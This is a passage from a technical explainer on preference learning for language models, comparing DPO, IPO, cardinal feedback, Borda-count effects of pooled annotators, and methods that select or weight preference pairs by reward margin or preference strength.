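However, pairs are rarely isolated, because the same weights score all of them. Suppose 1,000 prompts have one labelled pair each, in which one answer cites a source and the other doesn't, and annotators choose the answer with the source 900 times. A model that can tell the answers apart only by this feature will fit a score gap of ln 9, the same gap it would fit if ten people had judged each pair and nine had chosen the answer with the source. *ResponseRank* (2025), which proposes a way to learn preference strength, adds that a single scoring function also has to be consistent across pairs. If A leads B by 1 and B leads C by 1, then A must lead C by 2. Single labels therefore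 carry some information about the size of gaps, but the model learns something closer to an average for pairs of a certain kind than a measurement of any one pair.

### IPO's finite target

Azar and colleagues propose identity preference optimization (IPO), which replaces DPO's logistic loss with a squared one. In terms of the implicit reward, and up to a constant factor, the loss for a preference pair is

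```
( r̂(chosen) − r̂(rejected) − ½ )²
```

The loss is zero when the implicit reward margin is one half, and it increases if the margin grows beyond that. When annotators disagree about a pair, the margin that minimizes the average loss is p − ½, where p is the share of annotators who prefer the first response.

| Share preferring A | Fitted gap, logistic loss | Fitted gap, IPO |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 0 |
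| 60% | 0.41 | 0.10 |
| 90% | 2.20 | 0.40 |
| 99% | 4.60 | 0.49 |
| 100% | no limit | 0.50 |

Under IPO's loss, beta again controls how close the model stays to the reference model. If two answers are equally likely under the reference model and everyone prefers the first, DPO's optimum gives the first answer 100% of the probability for any beta. IPO's optimum gives it 99.3% at a beta of 0.1, 62% at 1 and 51% at 10.

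IPO limits the gap but doesn't measure it, because with one label per pair, every pair has the same target, as *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) also observes. With more than two answers to a prompt, IPO's best policy depends on how often each answer wins against the others in the pool, so it changes with the choice of answers to compare. *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (2026) derives this dependence. Azar and colleagues tested IPO only on toy problems with three or four possible answers. In those tests, DPO put nearly all the probability on an answer that had won both of its comparisons, at every beta they tried, while IPO stayed closer to the reference model as beta rose. These results confirm the mathematics, but a language model trained for one pass over its data may never get close to DPO's extreme optimum.

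### Agreement is not importance

Even unlimited labels on every pair would leave the size of the quality gap open. Khorasani, Mikkola and Grossglauser (2026), in *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization*, write the Bradley-Terry model with an explicit noise level q, which can differ from prompt to prompt:

```
P(A preferred to B) = σ( ( r(A) − r(B) ) / q )
```

If the quality gap between A and B is 2 and the noise level is 1, 88% of annotators prefer A. If the gap is 4 and the noise level is 2, it is still 88%. Doubling every gap together with the noise leaves all choice probabilities unchanged, so choices determine only the ratio of gap to noise.

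This would do little harm if the noise were the same for every prompt. All the rewards would be wrong by the same factor, and developers could correct for it when they tune beta. But annotators spot a spelling mistake at once, while they may need expert knowledge to notice a wrong dose in medical advice. If the noise varies with how hard a difference is to see, the fitted rewards exaggerate obvious gaps relative to subtle ones. Khorasani and colleagues show that a single comparison cannot determine a prompt's noise level, and they use preference-strength labels to help estimate it.

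Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, give an example with two easy judgements. In the first pair, the answers differ only by an obvious spelling error. In the second, one answer gives accurate health information and the other gives dangerous advice. Nearly every annotator picks the better answer in both pairs, so the fitted reward gaps are about equal, even though correcting the spelling matters far less than correcting the health advice.

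The Bradley-Terry score predicts choices correctly here, and one could argue that it was only meant to do that. But RLHF averages this score over prompts and uses the average to prioritize improvements. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) makes the same objection in economic terms, arguing that maximizing the learned reward is not the same as maximizing welfare without further assumptions about what that reward represents.

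### What ordinal labels cannot decide

Ordinal feedback records only which answer is better, while cardinal feedback also records by how much. Whitfill and Slocum prove that no training algorithm that uses only ordinal feedback can pick the best available model for every possible set of preferences.

The proof needs just two candidate models and two prompts. Say the first model gives the better answer to a medical question, and the second gives the better answer to a request for a wedding speech. A developer who cares more about the medical question prefers the first model, while one who cares more about the speech prefers the second. Both developers agree about which answer is better on each prompt, so they produce identical labels. An algorithm that receives identical data must return the same model to both, so one of them gets the wrong model, however many labels of this kind they collect.

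The theorem assumes noiseless labels, so it doesn't rule out getting some cardinal information from how often people disagree. The spelling example is the argument against relying on disagreement rates for this. The theorem is also a worst-case result. If one model is better on every prompt, ordinal labels are enough to identify it.

Importance also matters only if training has to trade one prompt off against another. A language model may have to do this, though a tabular policy never would. As evidence of such trade-offs, Whitfill and Slocum followed 100 held-out pairs through a DPO run and found that 27% had a higher loss than at the start. This suggests trade-offs, but the loss on a held-out pair can also rise because its label was wrong or because the model generalized badly.

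### Asking people what an improvement is worth

Whitfill and Slocum collected cardinal feedback by asking five labelers how much they would pay to replace one answer with the other. Their dataset has over 25,000 judgements on conversations from Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare models, and from Anthropic's dialogue data. The labelers reported that naming an amount took only about 6–10% longer than an ordinary comparison. Whitfill and Slocum divided each labeler's amounts by the standard deviation of those amounts to put them on a common scale. In one pair with a high value, 6.34, the rejected answer to a question about data structures was just "#NAME?", a spreadsheet error. In a pair with a value of 0.13, both answers explained the term "nuclear family" acceptably.

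Their cardinal version of DPO, called CDPO, has nearly the same loss as IPO, but the stated value w takes the place of the fixed target of one half:

```
( r̂(better answer) − r̂(worse answer) − w )²
```

On held-out pairs, CDPO's implicit reward margins predicted the stated values with 56% lower squared error than DPO's did. This shows that the stated values are more than noise, since CDPO could not otherwise have learned to predict new ones. It is weaker evidence about how much DPO misses, because CDPO was trained on the same quantity the test measures. DPO's margins are also in log-odds, so part of DPO's error may come from a mismatch of units.

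Whitfill and Slocum also argue that the amounts contradict the Bradley-Terry model because their distribution is more sharply peaked than a logistic curve. This argument fails because the model assumes a logistic distribution only for the noise in judging a given pair and makes no prediction about how quality gaps vary from one pair to another.

The most direct comparison of the two methods used pairs of models that differed on only three prompts. Labelers compared and priced the answers, then said which model they preferred overall. In 401 trials, CDPO favoured the labeler's preferred model 90% of the time and DPO 83%. The two methods disagreed in only 48 trials, in which CDPO was right 92% of the time and DPO 33%. Ordinal labels were enough in most cases, although the theorem shows that they can't guarantee the right choice.

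In a second experiment, an existing reward model supplied the labels. CDPO received its exact score differences and DPO only their signs. A 7-billion-parameter Mistral model trained with CDPO had a 50% higher mean reward than one trained with DPO, and it did better after 2,000 steps than the DPO model did after 14,000. Because the labels were noise-free and the same reward model scored the results, this gain is closer to an upper limit on what cardinal labels can add than to a forecast for human labels.

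The third experiment trained the same kind of model on the human data.

| Measure | DPO | CDPO |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs the preferred answer | 51.1% | 51.6% |
| Same, weighted by willingness to pay | 52.8% | 56.7% |
| Same, weighted by importance as judged by Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 46.0% | 49.0% |
| Pairs that differ in substance | 44.8% | 47.2% |
| Pairs that differ in style | 66.7% | 55.6% |
| Wins against GPT-4 on Arena-Hard, a set of difficult prompts | 3.8% | 5.9% |

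The pattern is consistent with CDPO giving up minor improvements for major ones. But both methods are close to chance on the first measure, and the gains on the weighted measures are only 3 to 4 percentage points.

All of this relies on money being a good measure of quality. Whitfill and Slocum assume that an extra dollar is worth the same to a labeler however much they have already spent, so a $5 improvement is worth exactly five $1 improvements. Their labelers also named amounts they didn't have to pay, and a labeler pricing a medical correction has to guess what it would be worth to the patient. Dividing by each labeler's standard deviation removes differences in wealth, but it also removes the difference between a labeler who thinks most errors are serious and one who thinks few are.

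They also assume that training should serve one set of preferences, the developer's, so they don't address how to combine the preferences of people who want different things. That question is unavoidable with preference datasets, which normally pool the choices of many annotators.

### What averaging over people hides

If 60% of the pooled labels favor one answer, everyone may find the choice difficult, or 60% of people may be certain of that answer and 40% certain of the other. A reward model that doesn't know who gave each label fits the same reward gap of 0.4 in both cases. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, call this missing information hidden context, which can include the annotator's identity and the instructions they followed.

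Their main illustration is a chatbot that advises students on applying to college. Most users come from richer families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid program for low-income students. Suppose that an answer mentioning the grant is 1 unit worse for 80% of users and 20 units better for the other 20%. The average benefit is 3.2 units, so the chatbot should mention the grant. But the answer that omits it wins 80% of the comparisons, so the fitted reward is 1.4 lower for the answer that mentions it.

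Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that, with unlimited comparisons and a separate score for every answer, the fitted rewards rank answers by their Borda count. This is an old voting rule that, in this setting, ranks each answer by its average share of wins against all the others. The proof is short. At the minimum of the loss, changing the score of any answer A must not improve the fit, which requires

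```
average over B of σ( r(A) − r(B) )  =  average over B of P(A preferred to B)
```

The right side is A's Borda count. The left side rises with r(A), so an answer with a higher Borda count must have a higher reward. Azar and colleagues prove that, if a finite best fit exists, DPO and RLHF have the same optimal policy even when people's preferences do not follow the Bradley-Terry model. The Borda count result therefore also applies to DPO's implicit reward.

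An answer's Borda count depends on which other answers it is compared with. Suppose C is a clumsier paraphrase of B, and three of five annotators rank the answers A, B, C, while the other two rank them B, C, A. If they compare only A and B, A wins 60% of the time and gets the higher reward. If they also compare each of these with C, A still wins 60% of its comparisons, but B wins 70% because it always beats C. The best fit then puts B's reward 0.31 above A's, even though a majority still prefers A. Halpern and colleagues consider this a particular risk for language models, which easily produce many versions of the same answer.

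The Borda count can be a reasonable compromise because it favours answers that most people find acceptable. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that giving full weight to people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous. They also prove that the fitted rewards rank answers by average value if differences between people amount to random noise with the same distribution for every answer. But they prove that no algorithm can recover that ranking in general, even from unlimited comparisons. In the Pell Grant example, the labels would be the same if the poorer students gained 2 units instead of 20, but the average would then favour leaving the grant out.

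*Distortion of AI Alignment* (2025) calculates how much this can reduce average value in the worst case. Depending on how developers choose the pairs, the best possible policy can beat the one from RLHF or DPO by a factor that grows exponentially with how consistently each person chooses the answer they value more, or even by an unbounded factor. *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited*, a reply by Oko, Ulichney and colleagues, analyzes RLHF with limits on the size of the rewards and concludes that it is a decent way to serve the average user. Neither worst-case analysis measures the loss in an actual dataset.

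Comparisons do contain some traces of disagreement. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained reward models that give each answer a distribution of scores instead of a single score, using Anthropic's dialogue data, in which annotators judged half the pairs by helpfulness and half by harmlessness. In one version of the method, the answers accounted for 89% of the variation in scores when the model trained only on the helpfulness pairs, 77% with only the harmlessness pairs, and 53% with both. The model had no information about which criterion applied to each pair, so the drop shows that it picked up the conflict from the labels alone.

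The extra information was useful. On prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers, an ordinary reward model trained on both sets scored the harmful answer above the safe one 25% of the time. Another version of the distributional model, which scored each answer by the low end of its distribution, did so 13% of the time. The distributional version's accuracy on helpfulness was 66%, compared with 68% for the ordinary model.

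### Preferences that run in a circle

Sometimes no set of scores can match the majority preference on every pair. If one annotator ranks three answers A, B, C from best to worst, a second ranks them B, C, A, and a third ranks them C, A, B, then two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. To match these majorities, A would have to score higher than B, B higher than C, and C higher than A, which is impossible.

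The best Bradley-Terry fit gives all three answers the same reward and predicts an even split for each pair. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) argues that, in practice, randomness in training will leave one of them slightly ahead. A small beta magnifies this lead. At a beta of 0.1, a lead of 0.1 makes that answer 2.7 times as likely relative to the others.

Liu, Long and colleagues (2025) prove in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* that scores can match every majority preference if and only if there is no cycle, such as majorities preferring A to B, B to C, and C to A. They also prove that, with three or more labelers, the probability of at least one cycle rapidly approaches 1 as the number of answers grows.

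The second result is less damaging to reward models than it sounds. It assumes that each labeler builds a ranking by repeatedly picking one of the remaining answers, with probability proportional to its hidden value. The chance that a labeler ranks A above B is then exactly a Bradley-Terry probability. The cycles therefore come from taking the majority of a small panel, and a score can still describe the wider population perfectly. A single cycle among thousands of answers also need not affect the best ones. Real cycles in a population's preferences are possible, but the theorem gives no estimate of how common they are.

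In one of Azar and colleagues' toy tests, three of the four answers form a preference cycle, and the fourth beats each of them 75% of the time. At a beta of 0.1, IPO favoured the fourth answer, while DPO favoured one that beat a single rival 99% of the time but lost to each of the other two more than half the time. The researchers attribute DPO's choice to the 99% win rate. However, the fourth answer has the highest Borda count, so an exact DPO fit to these probabilities would also have ranked it first. The difference probably came from the sampling or the training.

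One alternative, Nash learning from human feedback, does not give each answer a single score. It trains a model to predict which answer wins each comparison, then looks for a policy that no other policy beats more than half the time. For the three-way cycle, that policy produces each answer a third of the time.

### What a model can learn from two weak answers

A label can be very useful even if it doesn't show how much better one answer is than the other. In *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) trained models on pairs in which both answers came from weaker models. Training Llama 3.1 8B to imitate the chosen answers lowered its average score on eight benchmarks from 63.9 to 56.1. Training it with DPO on the same pairs instead raised the score from 63.9 to 64.5.

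The gain was larger for Tülu-3-8B-SFT, an open model that had not yet had preference training. Geng and colleagues took the chosen answers from a Qwen 2.5 model with 3 billion parameters and the rejected ones from the 1.5-billion-parameter version. They assumed that the larger model's answer was better, which matched GPT-4o's judgement 80.5% of the time. DPO on these pairs raised the average over eleven benchmarks from 57.2 to 63.4. Training on the original Tülu 3 preference data, which had answers from much stronger models and labels from GPT-4o, gave 63.0.

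Geng and colleagues explain this result with a simple classifier, where a model is a direction in space and its accuracy depends on how closely that direction matches the true one. Suppose the better teacher's direction has a component of 0.3 along the true direction and the worse teacher's has 0.1. Subtracting the second from the first leaves 0.2, so the difference points the right way even for a student that already has 0.6. The difference also contains the teachers' errors, but in a space with many dimensions these are unlikely to align with the student's own errors. They prove that a limited amount of training on such pairs then improves the student with high probability. A language model is far more complicated, so the proof makes the result less surprising but doesn't establish that language models improve for the same reason.

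The quality gap affected the results, although no label recorded it. Geng and colleagues built 21 datasets from all pairings of seven Qwen models and had GPT-4o rate the answers from 1 to 5. Benchmark scores after training rose with the average gap up to about 0.55 points and then levelled off. Two datasets made the model worse. Both took the chosen answers from the 72-billion-parameter model and the rejected answers from one of the next two sizes down, so even the rejected answers were much better than what the model in training could write.

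A smaller experiment separates the direction of a quality difference from its size. Geng and colleagues defined an answer's quality as its number of bold section headings and trained Llama 3.2 3B on answers with two or three.

| Training | Chosen answer | Rejected answer | Average headings after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 5.9 |
| Imitation | 3 headings | – | 4.4 |
| DPO | 3 headings | 2 headings | 81.1 |
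| DPO | 2 headings | 3 headings | 1.1 |
| DPO | 3 headings | 3 headings | 6.1 |

The model was trained on pairs that differed by a single heading. It learned to write more headings and ended up turning nearly every word into one.

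## Does a larger reward margin mean a larger difference in quality?

Developers often treat a reward margin as a measure of how much better one answer is than another. They discard preference pairs with small margins because the two answers seem about equally good, or give more weight in training to pairs with large margins because the choice seems to matter more. Researchers disagree about which pairs to keep, partly because they use "margin" for several quantities.

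### Four quantities that are easy to confuse

In the sky example, the quality gap is how much better the scattering answer is than the sea answer, as judged by the people whose preferences the model should learn. Nobody can observe it directly. Preference strength is an annotator's rating of the gap, such as "slightly better" or "much better". The explicit reward margin is the difference between a reward model's scores for the two answers, which was 1 in the earlier example. The implicit reward margin comes from the probabilities the policy and the reference model assign to the two answers, and it was 0.21 after a few steps of DPO.

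Reward margins have no common unit. A reward model trained on preference pairs gives margins in log-odds, while one trained to predict ratings gives them in rating points. DPO's implicit reward margin is proportional to beta, so computing it for the same policy with a beta of 1 instead of 0.1 makes it ten times as large. Explicit and implicit margins are both negative when the model scores the rejected answer higher.

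Several loss functions also subtract a number from the reward margin before applying the logistic function. Many papers call this number a margin too, but "offset" is a less confusing name.

### Why training keeps widening margins

The logistic loss never reaches zero, so training keeps widening the margins of pairs the model already orders correctly, whether the chosen answer is slightly or far better. Each training step is scaled by σ(−m), where m is the pair's margin.

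Suppose a reward model orders three pairs correctly, with margins of 0.5, 1 and 3. Doubling all its scores keeps the order within each pair but lowers the average loss from 0.28 to 0.15. In *Less is More*, a study of how to select preference pairs, Deng, Zhong and colleagues (2025) point out that if a model can order every training pair correctly, scaling up its weights always lowers the loss further. They conclude that training needs regularization or early stopping.

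Deng and colleagues show that random labelling errors have the opposite effect, shrinking the fitted weights towards zero. If every label were a coin flip, the best fit would give every pair a margin of zero. The overall size of a model's margins therefore depends on how long training lasted and how reliable the labels were, so a margin of 4 from one model doesn't indicate a larger quality gap than a margin of 2 from another.

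Implicit reward margins grow as the policy trains, which causes trouble for methods that use a fixed threshold. Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu (2026), in *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization*, look for wrong labels by checking which pairs have strongly negative margins. A fixed threshold would flag more and more pairs during training, so they divide each margin by a robust estimate of the standard deviation of all the margins.

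Within a single model, the relative sizes of margins could still be informative, but they exaggerate differences that are easy to see, such as the spelling error.

### Margins also depend on how developers build the pairs

Developers often build preference pairs by best-of-N sampling. They generate N answers to a prompt, take the best as the chosen answer, and take one of the others as the rejected answer. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data*, work out what reward the logistic loss extracts from such pairs. Their cleanest result is for a rejected answer that is a fresh random sample. If each individual answer is rare, it simplifies to

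```
reward margin between A and B = (N − 1) × log( F(A) / F(B) )
```

where F(A) is the share of the generating model's answers that are no better than A. An answer at the 90th percentile has an F of 0.9.

| Answers compared | N = 2 | N = 4 | N = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90th percentile and 50th percentile | 0.6 | 1.8 | 8.8 |
| 50th percentile and 10th percentile | 1.6 | 4.8 | 24.1 |

Across each row, the answers and the quality gap between them stay the same. The margin grows only because the developers generated more candidates. It is also much larger for the lower-ranked pair, although both pairs are 40 percentiles apart. The formula uses only the answers' ranks, so the margin wouldn't change if the 90th-percentile answer were far better.

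In practice, developers usually pick the rejected answer from the same N candidates as the chosen one, either at random or by taking the worst. The better answer then wins every comparison, so the loss has no finite minimum unless something limits the rewards. Pukdee and colleagues prove that, with such a limit, the fitted margins approach those of the independent-sample versions as N grows.

A wider margin makes a small estimation error less likely to reverse the order of two answers. But a large N also concentrates the comparisons on a few very good answers and leaves out the middle of the range. In a test on prompts from UltraFeedback, a reward model trained on 2,048 pairs with N = 16 was as accurate as one trained on 8,192 pairs with N = 2, but the N = 16 pairs required twice as much generated text. Pukdee and colleagues therefore recommend a large N when labels are scarce and a small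 N when generating answers is the main constraint.

### How well the measures agree

How strongly people prefer one answer to another agrees closely with the difference between their ratings of the two. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024), in *HelpSteer2-Preference*, asked annotators to rate two answers on a five-point scale and then say whether one was slightly better, better or much better. The average preference, scored from −3 to 3, had a correlation of 0.90 with the difference in helpfulness ratings.

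That figure makes the labels look more reliable than they are. The same annotators gave both judgements in the same task, and Wang and colleagues averaged only the three most similar preferences for each pair. They also discarded the 10% of pairs on which even these three were more than two points apart. In the raw data, agreement between annotators on direction and strength was 0.49, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Strength labels still add some information, because annotators consistently preferred one answer in 45.5% of cases where both had the same helpfulness rating.

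Khorasani and colleagues tested whether one person's stated strength of preference predicts another person's choice, using HelpSteer3, a larger dataset of the same kind. They set aside one annotator's judgement and looked at pairs on which the remaining annotators agreed about the better answer. The held-out annotator agreed with them 96.4% of the time when their average strength was 1.5 or less, and 100% of the time when it was higher.

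The perfect agreement may come from the way the dataset was cleaned. If HelpSteer3 has the same two-point limit on disagreement as HelpSteer2, it excludes any pair where a third annotator contradicts two others whose average is above 1.5. Khorasani and colleagues conclude only that strength labels carry relevant information. The test can't show whether "much better" means a larger quality gap or just one that is easier to see.

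Implicit reward margins match ratings much less well. Chittepu, Singhal and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences*, trained Llama 3.2 3B with DPO on UltraFeedback, a dataset in which language models scored every answer. On test pairs, they compared the implicit reward margin with the difference between the two scores. The Pearson correlation was 0.29, which means that a straight-line fit accounts for about 9% of the variation. The Spearman correlation, which uses only rank order, was 0.30. The policy gave the chosen answer the higher implicit reward in 71% of pairs, so the implicit reward was considerably better at identifying the better answer than at measuring how much better it was.

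With only 5,000 training pairs, the correlations fell to 0.12 and 0.14, and reward accuracy fell to 63%. The scores are imperfect because they come from language models rather than the people who would use the answers, so a low correlation doesn't prove that the implicit reward is inaccurate.

Deng and colleagues plotted implicit against explicit reward margins on UltraFeedback and also found only a weak relationship. Many pairs with large positive implicit margins had strongly negative explicit ones, and the reverse was also common. The implicit margins of two Llama 3.2 models, with 1 billion and 3 billion parameters, agreed closely, so these margins can't be mostly random noise. But both models belong to the same family and learned from the same data in the same way, so they may share the same errors.

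Margins from different explicit reward models don't always agree either. Deng and colleagues used one reward model to select the pair with the largest margin from each set of several answers, then scored those pairs with a second reward model of similar benchmark accuracy. Many of the pairs were ambiguous according to the second model's scores.

### Which pairs are worth training on?

Selecting pairs by explicit margin can conflict with selecting them by implicit margin. *Larger or Smaller Reward Margins to Select Preferences for Alignment?* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with two real pairs. In the first, both margins are large. Developers who look for clear labels would keep this pair, while those who look for something the model hasn't learned yet would drop it. In the second, both margins are small, so the first group would drop the pair and the second would keep it.

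In *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap*, Qi, Xu and Jin (2025) chose pairs with small implicit margins because the factor σ(−m) in DPO's gradient gives more weight to pairs the model has not yet separated. They selected 10% of each of four datasets and used the subsets to train both explicit reward models and DPO policies. Their method did better than five other ways of selecting the same amount of data, and beat training on the full dataset in over 67.5% of cases.

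The gradient argument doesn't fully explain these results. Qi and colleagues usually compute the margins with a different model that has already had preference training. When the new model starts DPO, all its implicit reward margins are zero, so every pair gets the same weight. Their method also ranks pairs by signed margin, so it first selects those with negative margins, where the selecting model scores the rejected response higher than the chosen one. These include both hard pairs and mislabeled ones.

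Deng and colleagues instead keep pairs for which both margins are large. They convert each margin to a probability between 0 and 1 that the label is right, then combine the probabilities as if they were independent pieces of evidence:

```
P = p₁ p₂ / ( p₁ p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) )
```

Combining two probabilities of 0.9 gives 0.99, but combining 0.9 and 0.1 gives only 0.5. Models trained on the 10% of UltraFeedback that this method ranked highest scored 3 to 8 percentage points higher on AlpacaEval 2 than models trained on the full dataset. In AlpacaEval 2, a language model compares the tested model's answers to 805 instructions with reference answers.

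Huang and colleagues subtract one margin from the other:

```
alignment potential = | explicit reward margin | − | implicit reward margin |
```

At DPO's ideal solution, the implicit reward margin equals the explicit one, so the difference between them estimates how much the policy still has to learn from a pair. By this measure, the policy has little left to learn from either of the two example pairs, because their implicit margins already match the explicit ones.

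The absolute values are meant to guard against errors by the reward model. In one pair, the reward model preferred a wrong answer by 6.2, while the language model preferred the correct one by 5.5. Without absolute values, the pair would score 6.2 + 5.5 = 11.7, nearly seven times the average. With them, it scores 0.7, below the average of 1.3. However, the measure also rejects pairs on which the language model is confidently wrong, and those may be the most useful pairs for training it.

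| Explicit margin | Implicit margin | Large explicit margins | Small implicit margins (Qi and colleagues) | Both large (Deng and colleagues) | Alignment potential (Huang and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large | Large | Keep | Drop | Keep | Drop |
| Small | Small | Drop | Keep | Drop | Drop |
| Large | Near zero | Keep | Keep | Drop | Keep |
| Large | Strongly negative | Keep | Keep | Drop | Drop |

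Huang and colleagues compared three of these ideas by training Llama 3 8B and Gemma 2 9B on the top 40% of pairs under each. Selecting pairs by large explicit margins, small implicit margins or alignment potential worked better than selecting a random 40%. Alignment potential did best, beating random selection by 2.5 and 6.2 points for the two models on AlpacaEval 2, and by 4.7 and 7.1 points on Arena-Hard.

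One likely reason opposite rules can both help is that "implicit margin" means something different in each study. Deng and colleagues first train a small model with DPO on a random sample of the dataset, so a large margin is further evidence that a label is right. Huang and colleagues compute margins before preference training, when DPO's implicit reward is zero for every answer. They instead use the reward from SimPO, a DPO variant that uses an answer's average log-probability per token, so a small margin means that the model starts out with no clear preference. It therefore makes sense for Deng and colleagues to select large margins and for Huang and colleagues to select small ones.

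The best choice should also depend on how many labels are wrong. If nearly all are right, a pair that the model gets wrong is useful for training, but if many are wrong, that pair may well be mislabeled, and one label isn't enough to tell. Luo and colleagues prove this for the case where each label has a 50% chance of being flipped. Even someone who knew the true reward margin would be wrong about whether the label was flipped 27% of the time for a margin of 1, and 5% of the time for a margin of 3.

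Their method gives each pair a weight that can fall from 1 to 0, at which point training treats the label as reversed. When they deliberately flipped 10–30% of the labels, the win rate of the policy trained with this method did not fall as the errors increased, and it was higher than that of ordinary DPO trained on clean labels. Artificial flips are easier to correct than real disagreements, which may have no correct label.

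### Adding preference strength to the loss

Instead of guessing the quality gap from margins, developers can ask annotators for it and use the answer in training. In *Llama 2* (2023), the report on a family of open language models, annotators marked the chosen answer as significantly better, better, slightly better, or negligibly better. The explicit reward model's loss subtracts an offset m that is larger for stronger preferences:

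```
loss = −log σ( r(chosen) − r(rejected) − m )
```

The offset made the reward model more accurate on pairs with clear differences, and a larger offset increased accuracy further. The offset also pushed scores towards the extremes, splitting them into a high group and a low group. Such a reward model separates good answers from bad ones but is less useful for grading the answers in between.

Amini, Vieira and Cotterell (2024), in *Direct Preference Optimization with an Offset*, do the same for DPO. Their loss, ODPO, is

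```
loss = −log σ( r̂(chosen) − r̂(rejected) − Δ )

where Δ = α × f( score(chosen) − score(rejected) )
```

The scores come from people or from an automatic measure, f is any increasing function, and α scales the offset. The Bradley-Terry model gives the probability that the chosen answer's reward is higher after random noise is added to both rewards. Amini and colleagues show that, with a particular kind of noise, σ(margin − Δ) is the probability that the chosen answer's noisy reward is higher by at least Δ.

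Suppose one pair has two correct explanations of why the sky is blue, and an annotator calls the clearer one slightly better. A second pair has the answers about scattering and the sea, and the annotator calls the scattering answer much better. If these strengths count as 1 and 3, f leaves them unchanged, and α is 0.5, then the offsets are 0.5 and 1.5. Both pairs currently have an implicit reward margin of 1.

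| Pair | Offset | Loss | Force widening the margin | Margin needed for a loss of 0.31 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either pair, ordinary DPO | 0 | 0.31 | 0.27 | 1.0 |
| Slightly better | 0.5 | 0.47 | 0.38 | 1.5 |
| Much better | 1.5 | 0.97 | 0.62 | 2.5 |

With the offset, the pair with the stronger preference needs a margin 1 higher to get the same loss, so training pushes its margin up more strongly. But the loss still keeps falling as either margin grows, so the offset doesn't set a target margin, unlike the squared loss that Whitfill and Slocum use with willingness to pay.

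Training on these labels also requires choosing a number for each one. Counting "much better" as 3 and "slightly better" as 1 assumes that one quality gap is three times the other, which the annotator never said. Different numbers would train the policy toward different margins from the same labels.

Amini and colleagues repeated the film review experiment of Rafailov and colleagues, using the sentiment classifier to set both the labels and the offsets. With 5,000 and 10,000 pairs, all the runs with the best trade-offs between reward and distance from the reference model used ODPO, and with 7,500 pairs two-thirds did. In the experiment on summaries with human ratings, ODPO's summaries also beat human-written ones more often on average than DPO's did. The gains were largest when there were few pairs, which we would expect if each offset adds information that more comparisons could partly replace.

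A constant offset, as in SimPO, doesn't use strength labels, and the right size depends on the data. In *ξ-DPO*, Fan, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained Pythia 2.8B on pairs with small reward gaps and on pairs with large ones. Raising the offset from 1 to 6 cut the win rate from 49% to 3% on the small-gap data, but left it at 30–31% on the large-gap data. ξ-DPO replaces the offset with a target for the relative difference between the two answers' average log-probabilities, which always lies between −1 and 1. Developers set the target from the spread of these differences before training. This makes tuning easier, but the target reflects the probabilities the model already assigns and adds no information about quality.

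Wang and colleagues compared the Llama 2 loss with one that multiplies the ordinary loss by the strength:

```
loss = −m × log σ( r(chosen) − r(rejected) )
```

A "much better" pair then counts as much in the loss as three "slightly better" pairs. The loss doesn't require a wider margin for the "much better" pair, but when the model can't fit every pair, training favors the strong preferences. Wang and colleagues trained 70-billion-parameter reward models on 6,766 pairs and tested them on RewardBench, which measures how often a model scores the better of two answers higher.

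| Loss | Starting from Llama 3.1 70B Instruct | Starting from a model trained on ratings |
|---|---|---|
| No strength information | 91.5 | 92.7 |
| Strength as an offset | 91.5 | 93.0 |
| Strength as a weight | 92.7 | 93.7 |

Using strength as a weight improved the score by about a point in both cases. The model trained only on helpfulness ratings scored 93.0, so ratings were at least as useful here as comparisons with strength labels. RewardBench checks only the order of the two answers, so we can't tell from these scores whether strength labels brought the margins closer to the quality gaps.

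### Asking which preference is stronger

Chittepu and colleagues did measure this. They also propose a different kind of label, on the grounds that people are better at comparing than at using a scale. Their annotator sees two preference pairs and says in which one the chosen answer wins by more. In training, the implicit reward margin of the weaker preference becomes the offset for the stronger one:

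```
loss = −log σ( margin(stronger pair) − margin(weaker pair) )
```

Training holds the weaker pair's margin fixed in this loss, because otherwise the policy could lower the loss by learning to prefer the wrong answer in that pair. Margins that serve as offsets for each other can also grow out of control, so Chittepu and colleagues limit the offset to a fixed range and compute it from a slowly updated copy of the policy.

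In the main experiment, the labels came from differences between UltraFeedback scores. When comparing preference pairs, even sampling makes every pair the stronger one equally often, while random sampling makes pairs with strong preferences the stronger one more often. The win rates come from UltraRM, a larger reward model trained on UltraFeedback.

| Training of Llama 3.2 3B | Pearson correlation with score differences | Spearman correlation | Reward accuracy | Win rate against DPO |
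|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.29 | 0.30 | 71.2% | – |
| Score difference as offset | 0.34 | 0.35 | 71.9% | 61.3% |
| Score difference as weight | 0.34 | 0.35 | 72.1% | 53.7% |
| Compared preferences, even sampling | 0.24 | 0.37 | 80.0% | 57.8% |
| Compared preferences, random sampling | 0.36 | 0.37 | 71.1% | 62.4% |

Training with the exact score differences as offsets raised the Pearson correlation on new pairs only from 0.29 to 0.34. Missing strength labels therefore explain only a small part of the mismatch. The rest must come from noise in the scores, from the loss, or from the difficulty of expressing these differences through the probabilities of whole answers.

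The policy with the highest reward accuracy also didn't write the best answers. With even sampling, reward accuracy was almost nine points higher than with DPO, but random sampling gave a higher win rate. Chittepu and colleagues found that sampling evenly improved accuracy on weak preferences but reduced it on strong ones. That is a bad tradeoff if strong preferences matter more, and reward accuracy doesn't show it because it counts every pair equally.

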